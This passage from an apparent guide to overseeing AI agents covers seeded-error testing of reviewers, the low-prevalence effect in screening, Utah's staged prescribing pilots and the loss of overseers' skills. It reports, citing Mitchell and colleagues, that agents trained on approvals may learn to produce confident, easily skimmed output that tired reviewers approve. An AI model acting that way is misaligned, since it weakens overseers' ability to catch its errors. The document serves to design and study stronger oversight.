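Suppose the example company seeds 30 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 24. The estimated catch rate is 80%. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a share p of n cases is the Wilson formula, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 24 of 30 errors in a test, their true catch rate is plausibly between about 63% and 90%. If the agent made 50 serious errors a year, reviewers would miss about 10 of them at the estimated rate of 80%, but the test result is consistent with anywhere from 5 to 19.

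This range applies to serious errors only if reviewers catch them as often as minor ones. If only three of the seeded errors were serious and reviewers caught all three, the range for serious errors would be 44% to 100%. The company should therefore seed serious errors far more often than they really occur.

Thirty errors are also too few to reveal a moderate decline. If reviewers caught 18 the next month, the catch rate would have fallen to 60%, but the drop could still be due to chance (p = 0.09). To detect a real fall from 80% to 70% reliably, the company would need about 300 seeded errors before the change and 300 after it. Most companies cannot test that much, so they will usually have to combine results from several months or settle for detecting only large drops.

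A team's average catch rate can hide a weak reviewer. If three people were each given 10 seeded errors and caught 10, 9 and 5 of them, the team would have caught 24 of 30. The interval for the third person's catch rate runs from 24% to 76%, so a manager should give them more test cases before concluding anything.

Finally, the errors that testers invent may be easier to spot than the ones an agent makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio that measures this difference:

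miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on errors seeded independently

If reviewers miss 20% of the errors planted to test them but 40% of the real errors found in an audit, their true catch rate is nearer 60% than 80%. One possible cause of the gap is that reviewers read the agent's account and adopt its assumptions. Past mistakes by the same agent therefore make better test cases than invented ones.

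### Rare threats in airport baggage

Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners with software that inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the image learns at once that it was a test. Airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to take remedial training.

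Airports need these tests partly because people miss rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%. Training does not remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these are extremes and rarity is not the only cause.

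When targets are rare, people examine fewer objects before they stop looking, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that most earlier research attributes the extra misses to this stricter threshold rather than to a weaker ability to tell targets from other objects.

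This is a reason to be cautious about many of the experiments described earlier. In the final Microsoft study and in the test of requests to send invoice data, half of the cases were wrong. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports only three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, and dangerous actions by an AI agent may be rarer still. People who review real agents could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than those participants did. The size of the difference is uncertain because comparing two account numbers is a different task from searching an X-ray.

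Making people take longer did not solve the problem. One research team tried seven remedies, and only one increased detection: short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also produced more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether test cases scattered through the work would help people find rare targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student did 250 trials in which 10% contained a T, and another 250 with the same share of Ts and 50 extra trials mixed in. The software showed the right answer after each extra trial. About half of the students did the extra trials in one burst, and 50% of those trials contained a T. For the other students, the extra trials were scattered and all contained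 a T. Both versions helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also searched longer before answering that no T was present, an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

In a later experiment, students had to look for both a T and an O. The test cases mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared in those cases more often. If the example company's test cases contain only wrong payment amounts, its reviewers may get better at checking amounts but not account numbers.

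Seeded cases are not always the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved.

### How seeded errors change the work

Planting errors to test reviewers also changes how well they review. Becker and colleagues conclude that their test cases worked by making targets seem more common. That helps reviewers, but it means the measured catch rate applies only while testing continues. A company that tests for one month and then stops should expect its reviewers to catch fewer errors afterwards.

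Test errors can also outnumber real ones. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and the company adds ten test errors, then ten of every 11 errors that reach a reviewer are tests. A reviewer who knows this may assume that a real fraud is another test. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when, and they should handle every suspicious case as if it were real.

If test cases look artificial, reviewers can learn to spot the tests instead of the errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that threat images sometimes have visual flaws or show implausible situations, which could make them less useful. A seeded supplier request should therefore have a normal history, normal attachments and a plausible amount.

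Caruso and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people who learned the result of every case became more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because the feedback taught them how rare the targets were. This suggests that software should tell reviewers how they did on seeded errors, but not tell them they were right each time they approve a harmless request.

A more serious danger is that someone acts on a test case. In Anthropic's experiment, the planted command could not run even if the tester approved it. The payment system itself should block a false payment in the same way, because a "test" label in the request could get lost on the way to the bank. The company should confirm that the block works by approving a test payment before it shows one to reviewers.

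A test can also do harm when the reviewer catches it. A reviewer who spots a fake request in Hartwell Paper's name might freeze the supplier's account or go to the police, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer decides. If the check includes a phone call, as it does for changes to bank details, the company can invent a supplier and have a colleague answer its phone.

### Loosening review in stages

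Utah's acne pilot requires approval of every prescription for the first 100 patients, then weekly review, and then a monthly check of at least 10%. Two independent physicians licensed in the state must approve each prescription in the first stage, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews.

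The company can move on only if the physicians and the app agree in at least 95% of cases and the app has not missed any "hard stop", regardless of how much time has passed. A hard stop is a rule that blocks or escalates patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The office requires this record across "hundreds of cases", so the first 100 patients may not be enough.

If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the sample size. But if the rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of finding no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, and 10,000 later prescriptions would include about 100. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, the physicians would need to check about 3,000 prescriptions and find no serious errors.

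This calculation assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only a share c, the limit becomes

3 / (n × c)

If checking catches 80% of errors, finding none in 100 prescriptions means the true error rate could be as high as 3.75%. The first patients also have to resemble the later ones. If they are unusually healthy, the test will reveal little about how the app handles people who take several other medicines.

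The agreement rate is uncertain for the same reason. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 98%. An app with a true agreement rate of 92% would still pass about 18% of the time.

The monthly sample will often miss a rare fault. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and two contain a serious error. A 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The state also requires immediate review of every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement, but a patient, pharmacist or physician must first notice that something is wrong.

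For acne creams, this seems a reasonable risk. It would be harder to defend for the heart drug flecainide, which the state has removed from Doctronic's renewal pilot. The office also changed that pilot's requirement for moving to the second stage from 250 renewals in total to 250 in each group of medications. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have had only 25 renewals, and even with no errors, its true error rate could have been as high as about 12%. With 250 error-free renewals in a group, that limit falls to 1.2%.

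### When to tighten it again

Some events should bring back full review at once, while others call for it only in part of the work. In Utah, a company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. A company that uses AI agents could set these triggers:

- One serious error, or one action that broke a fixed limit: stop the agent from taking that type of action by itself
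- A new model, tool or type of customer: approve every affected action until there is a new record
- A clear fall in the catch rate on seeded errors: reduce each reviewer's workload and find the cause
- A case that waits past its deadline: hold new actions of that type until the queue clears
- A sudden rise in overrides or complaints: audit a larger sample

The trigger for new models is easy to neglect. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns that vendors may change an AI tool significantly after a customer adopts it, with less scrutiny than it received at first. A clean record from 3,000 prescriptions is weak evidence of how a replacement model will perform.

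The company should choose what will trigger tighter review before it loosens review, because after an incident the team that depends on the agent will have reasons to call the incident a special case. Any reviewer should be able to tighten review immediately. Loosening it should require evidence and approval from someone outside that team, just as Utah's companies need the state's permission. Zhu and Cai would also require evidence that the system can detect failures and recover from them safely. For the example company, that means actually restoring a deleted record before it lets the agent delete records without approval.

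Going back to full review also requires people who can still do it. The company may have none if it has moved its reviewers to other jobs, or if they have not judged a case by themselves for a year.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this loss of ability is inherent in the job, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they warn that skills fade without use. Reviewers then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, or that an agent will follow its plan exactly.

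Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. The power stations she discussed did not learn from their operators' habits, but developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an AI agent did well and train the agent on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent learns to produce more of it, which makes careful review even less likely.

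The position paper reports no experiment of its own. The best-known direct measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

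This is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the period was short. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The study supports the claim that skills can fade with AI use, but it does not test whether people with faded skills become worse overseers, because it measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. The feedback loop has even less evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

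Some results suggest that oversight doesn't always weaken a person's judgement. In Green and Chen's bail and loan experiments, people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's seemed to learn from its earlier estimates. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County still noticed faulty scores while using their tool, though they had learned the job before they had it. Whether oversight weakens people's judgement probably depends on how much of the judging they still do themselves.

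Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it does not prove that people will fail to adapt. A company can find out whether its reviewers adapt by testing the same people every few months.

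Another objection is that AI systems will become reliable enough to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce it if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. Their reply is stronger for decisions that depend on what a user wants than for recognising destructive commands, which an automated checker already does better than most of the people tested.

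### Practice, rotation and friction

The remedies address different problems. A tired reviewer needs a break, and one whose skills have faded needs practice. A reviewer who can do the job but accepts the AI's answer too quickly may need an extra step before approving.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly practice the underlying task without AI. A physician who handles 100 acne cases a week could diagnose five of them before seeing the app's answer. This would exercise the physician's skill and provide an independent check on the app. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests measuring how many seeded errors reviewers catch without AI help, which would reveal a decline in their skill before the company needs them to take over.

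Rotation moves people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It can relieve boredom and fatigue, but it works poorly when people are moved to jobs they do not know. The finance reviewer who knows the suppliers should probably alternate between checking the agent's payments and preparing some by hand, rather than spend every second week on customer messages.

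Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before approving. The reviewer can record a judgement first, as described earlier, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This question can make them notice that they have trusted an unconfirmed email. Like written reasons, it can become a formality, so it belongs only on the few decisions where an error would be serious.

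Experiments support recording a judgement first, but there is much less evidence for regular unaided practice and rotation among people who oversee AI agents. A hospital group could test practice directly by randomly assigning half of its doctors to do some examinations each week without AI, then comparing both groups' unaided results after six months. To detect a difference as large as the one in Poland, it would need roughly 840 unaided examinations from each group.
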